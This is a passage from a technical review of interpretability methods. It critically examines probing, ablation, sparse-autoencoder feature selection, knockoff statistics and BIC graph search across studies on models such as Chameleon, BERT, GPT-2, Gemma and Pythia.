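The product hᵀv measures how far h extends along the axis, and α is the fraction of this component to remove.

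The main comparison used two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The navigation task is to determine whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point. The Boolean task, which serves as the control, is to determine whether a logical expression is true. If the axis carries spatial information that the model uses, removing the axis should reduce accuracy more on the navigation task than on the Boolean task. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the double dissociation (DD), the change in accuracy on the Boolean task minus the change on the navigation task.

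### Accurate probes with different causal effects

The first probe was a logistic regression that used the whole activation vector at the last input token to classify each prompt as coming from the navigation task or the Boolean task. The second probe made the same classification from only one number, the activation's position along the vision–language axis.

| Measurement | Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | BAGEL, understanding path |
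|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full probe | 1.000 | at least 0.999 |
| Accuracy of the one-dimensional probe | 1.000 | 0.729 (layer 27) |
| DD after removing the axis | +33.2 points | −7.3 points, not significant |

The full probe was about equally accurate at every layer of both models, so its accuracy did not help in choosing where to intervene. A probe can tell the two tasks apart without any spatial information because they use different words, such as "left" and "forward" in one and "True" and "False" in the other.

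The one-dimensional probe was perfect in Chameleon, where the intervention worked, but the axis's advantage over random directions did not match the intervention results. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on 22 random directions. In Chameleon's first seven layers, the axis was never more than about one standard deviation better than these. BAGEL's axis was 2.65 standard deviations better at layer 27, although removing it had no selective effect.

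### What the checks establish for Chameleon

Zhang and colleagues name three causal checks in their main text: task selectivity, direction specificity and layer localisation. In two supporting analyses, they test whether the damage grows with a task's spatial demands and whether restoring or strengthening the signal helps. In their appendices, they call this a four-check protocol but don't identify the fourth check.

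Chameleon passes the three main checks. Removing the axis at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points and raised Boolean accuracy by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had an effect as large. Removing the axis lowered accuracy by about 21 points at layers 6 and 7 and by at most 6 points at any of layers 0 to 4, but did not lower it at layer 20.

Removing a direction can also have a larger effect simply because the activations extend further along it and so change more. To test this, Zhang and colleagues scaled the removal of 20 random directions so that it changed the activations as much as removing the real axis did. Across layers 0 to 7, the random directions gave an average DD of −1.9 points, against 15.2 for the real axis. The size of the real axis's effect is less certain than its sign, since removing it from the same layers gave a DD of 20.0 points in another of their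 runs and 32.0 in a third.

The supporting evidence is mixed. Across seven tasks, performance tended to fall more on those that four language models had rated as more spatial. In a separate run, removing the axis at layer 5 lowered performance by 13.2 points, and adding a fixed amount of it back at layer 6 recovered 8.0. Random directions recovered 6.8 points on average, so the recovery was not specific to the axis. Strengthening the axis also made navigation worse.

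The low starting accuracy is a larger problem. Navigation is a yes-or-no task, so random guessing would get about half right, but Chameleon got only 42.0% right before the intervention and 14.4% after it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changes on such tasks partly reflect which answers the model tends to give. On one logic task, accuracy rose by 24.7 points after the removal, but the model had often given no answer beforehand.

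The paper's strongest claims therefore rest on other tests, including questions about what someone would see from a different position. Removing the vision–language axis from another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, cut its accuracy on the easier questions from 59.3% to 27.3%, with four options for each question. The model still completed almost all its answers, and removing random directions changed accuracy by at most 4 points. This is better evidence that a model uses the axis in spatial reasoning. The Chameleon results support only the narrower claim that removing the axis in the early layers disrupts performance on the navigation task.

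### Three explanations for a failed intervention

BAGEL's result might mean that the model does not use the spatial information in its understanding path, that Zhang and colleagues removed the wrong direction, or that other components compensated.

The path does contain spatial information. Zhang and colleagues trained another full probe on navigation prompts alone, so that it could not rely on differences between tasks. At layer 27, it predicted whether the route ended ahead of or behind the start with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. Removing 16 directions from this path lowered accuracy by 32.3 points on the control tasks and 19.7 points on the spatial ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the spatial information is mixed with information the model needs for many tasks. Removing larger subspaces cannot show whether the model uses the spatial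 part.

BAGEL's generation path gave a positive result. Removing its axis produced a DD of 16.8 points, which none of 22 random directions matched. Removal at the same strength also lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 53.6 points, so the axis affects spatial reasoning but isn't specific to it.

A badly estimated direction led Zhang and colleagues to a false conclusion about Chameleon-30B, a larger version of Chameleon. Seven methods found no selective effect, so they at first inferred that the larger model kept spatial reasoning separate from the difference between text and images. Those methods had estimated that difference from the table of token vectors or from artificial sequences of image tokens. When the researchers passed real images through the model's own image tokeniser, they got a different axis. They withdrew their earlier interpretation after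 finding that removing this axis from layers 12 to 23 reduced navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0% and left Boolean accuracy almost unchanged, at 55.2% compared with 55.6%.

Choosing directions by probe accuracy can also rule out one that has a causal effect. At layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, position along the axis distinguished navigation prompts from Boolean ones with only 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Yet removing the axis from the first nine layers lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 81.3% to 52.7%, with almost no effect on a logic task.

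### Correlated features in neighbouring layers

The vision–language experiments test whether one direction affects the model's output, but a graph of a network also needs evidence about the edges between components. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) built such a graph from statistical dependencies and then tested some of its edges by ablation. They used GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers, and a separate sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features for each layer. Pairing every feature with every feature in the next layer gives about 6.6 billion possible edges.

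For each pair, Balcells and colleagues calculated four similarity measures from 10 million tokens of text. Pearson correlation uses the strength of the activations. The other three use only whether a feature is active, which the researchers define as reaching at least 20% of its maximum activation. The last column of the table uses an invented example with 10,000 tokens. The upstream feature, in the earlier layer, is active on 100 of them. The downstream feature, in the later layer, is active on those 100 and 300 others. For simplicity, all activations in the example are either 0 or 1.

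| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Strength of the linear relation between the two activations | 0.49 |
| Jaccard similarity (overlap) | Tokens where both are active, divided by tokens where at least one is | 0.25 |
| Sufficiency | Share of the upstream feature's active tokens on which the downstream feature is active | 1.00 |
| Necessity | Share of the downstream feature's active tokens on which the upstream feature is active | 0.25 |

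"Sufficiency" and "necessity" are conditional frequencies, though their names sound causal. In the example, the upstream feature has perfect sufficiency even if both features respond separately to the same word.

Balcells and colleagues used these measures to look for approximate logic gates. A feature for mentions of Estonia had two upstream features with necessity of at least 0.999, one related to Baltic places and one to Estonian names. They treat this as an AND gate, but high necessity shows only that both upstream features are nearly always active when the Estonia feature is. An AND gate also requires the Estonia feature to become active whenever both upstream features are. High sufficiency for two upstream features is compatible with an OR gate, but a third feature could also activate the downstream one.

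Many other edges connected near-copies of the same feature. One chain of features for the word "panic" ran through the first six layers, with correlations of at least 0.97 between neighbours. The residual stream probably carries such features forward. An edge between them can be causal even if the layer in between does no new computation.

To test the edges, Balcells and colleagues first ran the model normally and recorded the features in the next layer. They ran the same text again, used the autoencoder to break the earlier layer's activations into features, and set one feature to zero. They then rebuilt the activations from the remaining features and added back the autoencoder's original reconstruction error, because otherwise flaws in the autoencoder would also have changed the next layer. Finally, they measured the average change in the downstream feature.

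Balcells and colleagues divided each similarity measure into ten ranges and sampled ten pairs per range for each of the 11 pairs of neighbouring layers, or about 1,100 pairs per measure. The average effect of ablation increased with similarity for all four measures, and the relationship was weakest for Jaccard similarity. They describe the link between Pearson correlation and causal effect as weak. They plot the effects without giving a correlation coefficient or the share of edges that the test confirmed.

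The graph is therefore mainly useful for choosing candidate edges to test. Some of the statistical relationships may also have arisen by chance, because about 86% of feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 were active together on no more than ten of the 10 million tokens.

Balcells and colleagues ablated one feature at a time, so their test would miss a real cause if another feature could compensate for its removal. They also recorded only the size of the average change, which does not show whether the upstream feature normally activates or suppresses the downstream one.

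### Removing grammar from BERT

Researchers had found a similar gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses in earlier language models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested how removing a grammatical property from BERT's activations affected its word predictions. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a classifier did little better than always choosing the most common label.

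Removing many directions can harm a model whatever those directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues removed an equal number of random directions as a control. The table gives their results for BERT's final layer when the model could see the word it had to predict, with accuracies in per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, original | After random removal | After targeted removal |
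|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

For coarse part of speech, removing random directions lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by about 4 points, while removing the targeted directions lowered it by 32. BERT's word prediction therefore depended on something in the targeted directions. Probes predicted phrase boundaries well above the 59% available from guessing, but removing the boundary information slightly improved word prediction. The final step from activations to words apparently did not need this information, although earlier layers may have.

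The evidence on dependency labels is much weaker. BERT's activation vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions left almost nothing, and random removal was nearly as harmful as targeted removal. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, they removed a nominal 820 directions, and accuracy fell from 56.98% to 4.67% whether the removal was targeted or random. By their own criterion, this experiment provides no evidence that BERT used the dependency labels.

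Random directions also don't control for other information that correlates with the property. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving the model the correct labels back and retraining its output layer. This fully restored accuracy for coarse part of speech, but they acknowledge that the original removal may still have taken out something else. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the removals with two newer methods, which also greatly reduced probe accuracy but changed the model much less. Some of the original damage may therefore have come from the removal method.

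Elazar and colleagues also found direct evidence that later layers can recover removed information. They removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, ran the remaining layers, and probed them. With the predicted word visible, probe accuracy was only about 6 to 13 points below normal. Their method removes only information that a linear classifier can find, so later layers can rebuild the property from what remains.

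### Lesions in image networks

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, made a similar comparison with groups of units in four image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each image class, they sorted the units in a layer by class selectivity and by average activation over all images, then divided them into a four-by-four grid with the same number of units in each cell. Class selectivity is the difference between a unit's average activation for that class and for other classes, and is unrelated to the selectivity of probes.

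Researchers trained a linear probe on each group of units, then set the whole group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. The probes did best on units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to others. In AlexNet, removing the units that responded much less did not affect recognition of the class. Removing units that were both highly selective for the class and highly active caused the largest drops in ranking. When this group was removed from one AlexNet layer, the correct answer fell nearly 300 places for bookcases, while for juncos, a kind of bird, it never fell more than 60 places in any layer.

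The highly selective and active group also mattered most in the other three networks, but in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 several other groups had substantial effects too. Hayne and colleagues studied 50 classes in AlexNet and only eight in each of the others.

Hayne and colleagues' results show that probe accuracy for a group of units poorly predicts the damage from removing that group. The results are weaker evidence about which units the networks use, because setting a highly active unit to zero changes it more than setting a less active one to zero. Hayne and colleagues did not match the size of these changes, but Zhang and colleagues later did so for Chameleon. Units that respond mainly to other classes may already be close to zero on a picture of a junco, so removing them would do little even if the network used their low activity to identify the bird. Activating those units on junco images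 would test whether it does.

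## Selecting neurons and features: sparse penalties and knockoffs

The interventions in the previous section tested directions, features and groups of units that researchers had already chosen. A researcher who starts from a whole network first has to reduce hundreds of thousands of neurons or features to a short list. Researchers often do this by training a probe on all of them to predict a property, with a penalty that sets most of the probe's weights to zero. They then treat the neurons or features with nonzero weights as the ones that carry the property.

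### How an L1 penalty chooses between near-copies

Let x_i be the activations of all the neurons on example i, and let the label y_i be 1 or −1. A logistic-regression probe with an L1 penalty chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(b+w\cdot x_i)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

The first sum measures how badly the probe fits the labels. The second penalises the absolute size of the weights, scaled by λ. Moving a weight away from zero adds λ per unit to the penalty, however small the weight, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it reduces the first sum by more than λ per unit. An L2 penalty uses the squares of the weights instead, so small weights add almost nothing to it and nearly every neuron gets some weight.

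The L1 penalty gives unreliable selections when neurons duplicate each other. Suppose neurons P and Q always have the same activation, and the probe's weights on them must add up to 1. Putting all the weight on P, all of it on Q, or 0.3 on one and 0.7 on the other gives the same predictions and the same L1 penalty. The L2 penalty is smallest only when each neuron has a weight of 0.5.

Now suppose Q's activation is always 1% larger than P's. A weight of about 0.99 on Q has the same effect as a weight of 1 on P, so the L1 probe puts all its weight on Q and none on P. The L2 probe hardly changes, with weights of about 0.495 on P and 0.500 on Q.

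In a real network, P and Q would differ by small fluctuations, and the L1 probe would give more weight to whichever fit the training labels slightly better. Another sample could reverse this. Zou and Hastie described this behaviour in 2005 and proposed combining the L1 and L2 penalties, which tends to keep correlated variables together.

### Hallucination neurons

In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a very small set of neurons, which they called H-Neurons, predicts when a language model will hallucinate, or produce content that the facts or the context do not support. They also reported that changing these neurons' activations changes the model's behaviour. In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the neuron selection on two related models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, and proposed five diagnostics for such claims in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*.

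Each model has 348,160 neurons in its feedforward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately. Cavus and colleagues used 2,000 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions that people typed into a search engine). The model answered every question ten times. The team labelled an example faithful if all ten answers matched the reference answer and hallucinated if none did, and discarded the rest. They then measured each neuron's contribution to the residual stream and trained an L1 probe to predict the label. They counted every neuron with a non-zero weight as an H-Neuron.

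On Gemma, the probe kept 9 neurons for TriviaQA (AUROC 0.811), 8 for BioASQ (0.974) and 4 for NQ-Open (0.628). AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random hallucinated example a higher score than a random faithful one, so guessing gets 0.5. MedGemma's scores were slightly lower on each collection. Cavus and colleagues conclude that they exceeded the original results on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the comparison tells us little because it sets AUROC against gains in accuracy on a different family of models.

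The labels depend on whether the model can answer a question at all, so the probe may detect unfamiliar questions rather than hallucinations. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so a question the model declined ten times would be labelled hallucinated even though the model had made nothing up.

### Correlated partners and unstable selections

Three of the diagnostics check the selection within one collection of questions. For the first, Cavus and colleagues found the unselected neuron whose activity correlated most strongly with that of each selected neuron. They treat it as a warning if this correlation is above 0.7 for more than about 30% of the selected neurons.

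To measure bootstrap stability, they drew five new training sets by sampling the original examples with replacement, and repeated the selection on each. They measured the overlap between every pair of sets of selected neurons by Jaccard similarity. Two sets of ten neurons that share seven have a similarity of 7/13, or 0.54.

To compare sparse and dense selection, they trained another probe with an L2 penalty, ranked the neurons by the size of their weights, and selected the same number of top neurons as the L1 probe had kept. The table gives the results for Gemma. The TriviaQA column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the probe kept 10 neurons.

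| Diagnostic | Warning level | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlated partner | Above about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Mean similarity of bootstrap selections | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| L1 selections also chosen by the L2 ranking | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

All nine results cross the warning levels, which Cavus and colleagues describe as rules of thumb. In total, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with another neuron. This supports their conclusion that the L1 probe picks representatives of correlated groups.

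The individual diagnostics are less decisive than they look in the table. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance, so one may be a poor substitute for the other. A more direct test would be to exclude the selected neurons, retrain the probe and check whether it predicts as well.

The probe also seems to select some of the same neurons in most bootstrap samples. A similarity of 0.47 between sets of ten means that they share six or seven neurons, whereas two random sets of ten from 348,160 would almost never share one.

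Correlated groups of neurons would produce low agreement between the penalties, but low agreement doesn't show that the selected neurons are unimportant. If 20 near-identical neurons equally share a total L2 weight of 1, each gets 0.05, and a single unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.2 ranks above them all. The L2 ranking can therefore miss the most informative group.

### Intervention and overlap

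The fourth diagnostic compares an intervention on the selected neurons with the same intervention on random neurons from the same layers. Cavus and colleagues multiplied the activations by 0 or 2 and measured the model's accuracy, using 500 questions and five random seeds. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons suppressed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
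|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

They report that suppressing the selected neurons had a significant effect that random neurons did not reproduce. However, their significance test compares suppression with the unchanged model, not with the random neurons. On Gemma, suppression lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.4. On MedGemma, the random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as the selected ones, although in the other direction. The evidence that the selected neurons matter is therefore weak.

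The direction of the effect is also puzzling. Suppressing neurons that cause hallucinations should make answers more accurate, if it changes accuracy at all, but accuracy fell. This is possibly because the selection rule keeps weights of either sign, so some of the neurons may be more active when the model answers correctly. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the intervention damaged the model's general abilities. For future work, they propose a stronger control that draws the comparison neurons from those correlated with the selected ones. This would test directly whether the selected neurons matter more than the neurons correlated with them.

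The last diagnostic is how much the selected neurons overlap across datasets and models. A similarity near zero is a warning. Gemma's selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, a similarity of 0.286. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one (0.077), and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Gemma's TriviaQA selection also shared three neurons with MedGemma's BioASQ selection (0.231). Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was in both of the larger overlaps, and Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for further tests.

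They calculate that random selection from all 348,160 neurons would produce an overlap of four with a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁷. This baseline is easy to beat because an L1 probe does not select at random, and neurons that vary a lot might appear in a probe for almost any property. Probes for an unrelated label on the same questions, similar to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, would show how much overlap to expect without a shared mechanism. The two models are also closely related, so some of the overlap could come from shared training.

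The transfer results give better evidence of correlated groups. Cavus and colleagues applied each Gemma probe to the other collections without retraining it. The NQ-Open probe shared no neurons with the BioASQ selection but reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so different neurons can carry much of the same information. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two labels, was only 0.540 because its cut-off did not transfer, even though it ranked the examples well.

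The study supports the claim that a few neurons are enough to predict the label, but not the stronger claim that hallucination is located in those neurons.

### Knockoff copies

Bootstrap samples show whether a selection is repeatable, but a repeatable selection can still contain false positives. Knockoffs are a statistical method for limiting the share of false positives. The researcher makes an artificial copy of every feature, constructed so that the copy has no connection of its own with the label. The researcher then selects from the originals and copies together, and uses the number of copies selected to estimate how many originals were selected by chance.

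*Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) sets out the conditions the copies must meet. The researcher must generate them without looking at the labels, and swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. The copies therefore have to reproduce the correlations between features. A feature is null if it is independent of the label once all the other features are known. If a null feature correlates with an informative one, its copy must do so to the same degree, or the comparison will be unfair.

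For features that follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, there is an explicit recipe. Given the features x on one example, the copy is

$$\tilde{x}=(I-S\Sigma^{-1})\,x+e,$$

where S is a diagonal matrix and e is random noise with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S. For a single feature with variance 1 and S = 0.75, the copy is a quarter of the original plus noise with variance 0.9375. It has the same variance as the original and a correlation of 0.25 with it.

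A larger S makes each copy less similar to its original, so the original can more easily score higher than the copy. But correlations between features limit S, because the noise cannot have negative variance. If every entry of S has the same value s, then s can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, that limit is 0.02, so each copy has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) points out that an exact copy satisfies all the conditions but leads to no selections, because no feature can score higher than its own copy. Knockoffs therefore tend to select none of a set of near-duplicates, whereas an L1 penalty selects one.

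### Choosing the threshold

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to SAE features from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The SAE has 32,768 features, too many for a reliable estimate of the covariance matrix, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. An L1 probe then received all 512 features and their 512 copies. The score for feature j is

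$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde{\beta}_j|,$$

where the two terms are the sizes of the probe's weights on the feature and on its copy. If a feature is null, it is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores at or below −t therefore estimates how many null features score t or more. The rule selects every feature with a score of at least t, using the smallest t for which

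$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q.$$

The target rate of false selections is q. Suppose q is 10%, and for some t there are 3 scores at or below −t and 40 at or above t. The ratio is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%, so this threshold is allowed. With only 39 scores at or above t, the ratio would be 10.3%, and t would have to rise. Because of the added one, the rule selects either no features or at least ten at this target.

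Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features scored at least that high. Under the rule, at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower.

### What the 129 selections mean

The knockoff guarantee limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false selections over repetitions of the whole procedure. It doesn't limit the share in any single run, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's statement that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". For example, if a method made no false selections in half its runs, and 20% of its selections were false in each of the others, its false discovery rate would be 10%. The knockoff copies are also random, and Enkhbayar used only one random seed, so we don't know how many of the 129 features would be selected again with another set of copies.

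The paper also concludes that the other 75% of the features represent noise or spurious correlations, but this does not follow because the method limits false selections, not missed ones. For example, two exact duplicates both count as null even if both carry the sentence's sentiment perfectly. Enkhbayar used the same s for all 512 features, and the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is never larger than the smallest feature variance, so a single feature with little variation could keep every knockoff copy close to its original.

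Enkhbayar interprets features with strongly negative scores as misleading patterns. But under the method, about half of the null features should score below zero, and these negative scores are used to set the threshold. The reported "signal-to-noise ratio" of 5.40 is the average score of the selected features divided by the average absolute value of the other scores. It is partly a result of selecting the highest scores. Even if all the scores were normally distributed noise, selecting the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2.

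Selecting a feature is evidence that it and the label are dependent, conditional on the other 511 features in the analysis. Enkhbayar left out 32,256 features, and a selected feature may have been chosen because it correlates with one of those. The label is a human judgement of the sentence, and the procedure does not use the model's output. Enkhbayar accepts that association does not imply causal importance and suggests adding interventions.

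### Gaussian copies of sparse features

The guarantee makes no assumption about how the label depends on the features, but it requires the correct distribution of the features. Enkhbayar claims to need no assumption of normality, yet generates the copies from a Gaussian distribution. SAE features are very different from Gaussian variables, because they are never negative and most are exactly zero most of the time.

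The feature with the third-highest score was active on 5.2% of the inputs, and its average activation over all inputs was 0.161, so it averaged about 3.1 when active. A Gaussian copy of this feature would almost never be exactly zero and would often be negative. The copy would be easy to tell from the original, so swapping them changes the joint distribution.

This can bias the scores. Suppose the label depends only on whether feature K is active, and feature J tends to be active on the same sentences. J is null, because it adds nothing once K is known. But the probe multiplies K's activation by a weight, which is a poor way to express whether K is active at all, so J can help correct the error. J's Gaussian copy cannot, because it is random noise added to a weighted sum of the original features, which the probe already has. J will therefore tend to beat its copy despite being null. If many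 features are like J, the number of negative scores will underestimate the number of false selections.

Barber and colleagues proved that the false discovery rate can exceed its target by at most an amount proportional to the error in the assumed distribution of each feature given the others. The real excess may be much smaller. They also point to earlier examples in which knockoff copies that matched only the means and covariances of heavy-tailed features failed to control the rate. A feature that is usually zero but occasionally large is a similar case.

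Estimating the covariance matrix from the same sentences is probably a smaller problem. *ARK* (2023) found that knockoffs still controlled the rate in simulations when the researcher estimated the features' distribution from the same data. To check the Gaussian copies, one could keep the real SAE activations, create artificial labels from a known set of features, and count how many features outside that set the method selects.

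### Interpretable features in random networks

Even a correct statistical selection would not show that the network learned the selected features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, as a baseline, on several random versions of each. One version was the model before any training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including the table of token vectors or leaving it as trained.

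To score the features, the researchers showed a language model text that activated a feature and asked it to describe the pattern. The model then used this description to try to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers of the largest model, though the random networks did somewhat worse in the smaller models. A control that replaced every token's vector with fresh noise scored close to chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

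The features themselves differed between trained and random networks. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. This spread increased in later layers of trained networks, while most features in random networks continued to respond to one or a few tokens. They therefore claim only that a high average score is insufficient evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

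Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. If an activation vector is a sum Dz of a few active features z, multiplying it by a random weight matrix M gives MDz, in which the same few features are active along new directions. An SAE can find these features even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make data sparser, and they don't determine which explanation matters more.

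A feature that responds to a single emotional word could pass the knockoff test in a random network too, as with the sentiment probes on random copies of BERT. Running the test on an untrained Pythia-70M would show how many of the 129 selections depend on training.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They report that their random baselines nearly match ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The closest matches mostly come from a version whose feature directions could move during training if they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the directions were fixed, the editing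 score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

In one comparison, however, completely fixed directions predicted concepts as well as trained ones, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. The test picks the best of tens of thousands of features for each concept, and some will match by chance.

Another check is whether a feature reappears when the SAE is retrained. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different random seeds. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but a distinct group reappeared in almost none. Removing these unstable features had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when the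 researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

The unstable features resemble the correlated neurons that an L1 probe selects from. Their individual directions changed with the seed, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that each SAE divides a shared region in its own way. That region would be a more reproducible graph node than any single unstable feature. However, its effective dimension is about 60% of that of the whole activation space, so it is too broad to locate a particular property.

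## Scoring graphs: the BIC penalty and hidden common causes

Sparse penalties and knockoffs select components that help predict a label. To build a graph, a researcher also has to decide which of those components depend on each other. A common method is score-based structure search, which scores each candidate graph on how well it fits the recorded data, minus a penalty for complexity, and looks for the best score. Biologists and medical researchers have long used it on gene and patient data, and researchers now also fit graphs to language-model features, as in Causal Concept Graphs for GPT-2.

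### Fit, penalty and search

The candidates are usually directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), whose arrows never form a loop. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. To score a graph, an algorithm fits a model that predicts each node from its parents and computes the likelihood L, which is the probability (or probability density) of the data under the fitted models. Adding an arrow can never lower the best likelihood, so a search for likelihood alone would favour the densest graphs. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty:

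$$\mathrm{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L,$$

where k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of observations. Lower is better. The penalty is closely related to the cost of the probe in a description length, because sending k parameters with the precision that n observations support takes about (k/2) log₂ n bits.

A typical search starts from a graph with no arrows. It tries adding, deleting or reversing one arrow at a time, keeps changes that lower the BIC, and stops when no such change is left. This is fast because the BIC is a sum of one term per node, so adding an arrow means refitting only the node it points to. *Embracing Discrete Search* (Wienöbst, Henckel and Weichwald, 2025) puts the limit for methods that guarantee the best-scoring graph at roughly 30 variables. On larger graphs, researchers have to use local searches like this one, which can stop before reaching the best-scoring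 graph.

The rule for one arrow is simple if each node is a weighted sum of its parents plus Gaussian noise. Let s² be the average squared error when predicting a node from its current parents. Apart from a constant, that node contributes n ln s² to −2 ln L. Let r be the partial correlation between the node and a candidate parent, meaning the correlation between what remains of each after a linear prediction from the current parents. Adding the candidate multiplies s² by 1 − r², so −2 ln L falls by −n ln(1 − r²). It also adds one parameter, which costs ln n. The search therefore accepts the arrow if

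$$-n\ln(1-r^2) > \ln n.$$

### When the common cause is in the data

In a Gaussian version of the earlier toy network, A = X + U and B = X + V, where X, U and V are independent with variance 1. U is A's own noise, and V is B's. A and B each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. The table applies the rule to 1,000 observations, with a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, for each arrow.

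| Candidate arrow | Partial correlation | Gain in fit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between X and A | 0.71 | 693 | Yes |
| Between X and B | 0.71 | 693 | Yes |
| Between A and B, without X as a parent | 0.50 | 288 | Yes |
| Between A and B, with X as a parent | 0 | About 1 | No |

A search that always takes the largest gain starts by linking X to A and X to B. The arrow between A and B would then improve the fit by only about 1, the average gain from fitting one useless parameter to noise. If the search had added that arrow earlier, it could now delete it, which would reduce the fit by about 1 and the penalty by 6.9.

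The score does not show that X drives A and B. The graphs A ← X → B, A → X → B and A ← X ← B all imply that A and B are independent once X is known, so they fit equally well and have the same BIC. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. A → X ← B is not equivalent to them, because it implies that A and B are independent until X is known. In that graph X is a collider, a node with two links pointing into it. Two DAGs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders, counting only those whose two parents are not linked. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) therefore describes the goal of this kind of search as finding the right equivalence class, which may contain many graphs. Inside a neural network, the order of the layers settles some directions, since a later layer cannot drive an earlier one while the network processes a given input.

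With enough data, BIC selects the right class if the model family is correct, the data include every common cause, and every independence in the data reflects a missing link in the graph (faithfulness). Leaving out a real arrow reduces the fit by an amount that grows in proportion to n, while the penalty for including it grows only with ln n. Arrows included by chance also become rarer as n grows. In the example, the useless arrow has about a 0.9% chance of passing the threshold of 6.9 at n = 1,000, and about a 0.07% chance of passing the higher threshold at n = 100,000.

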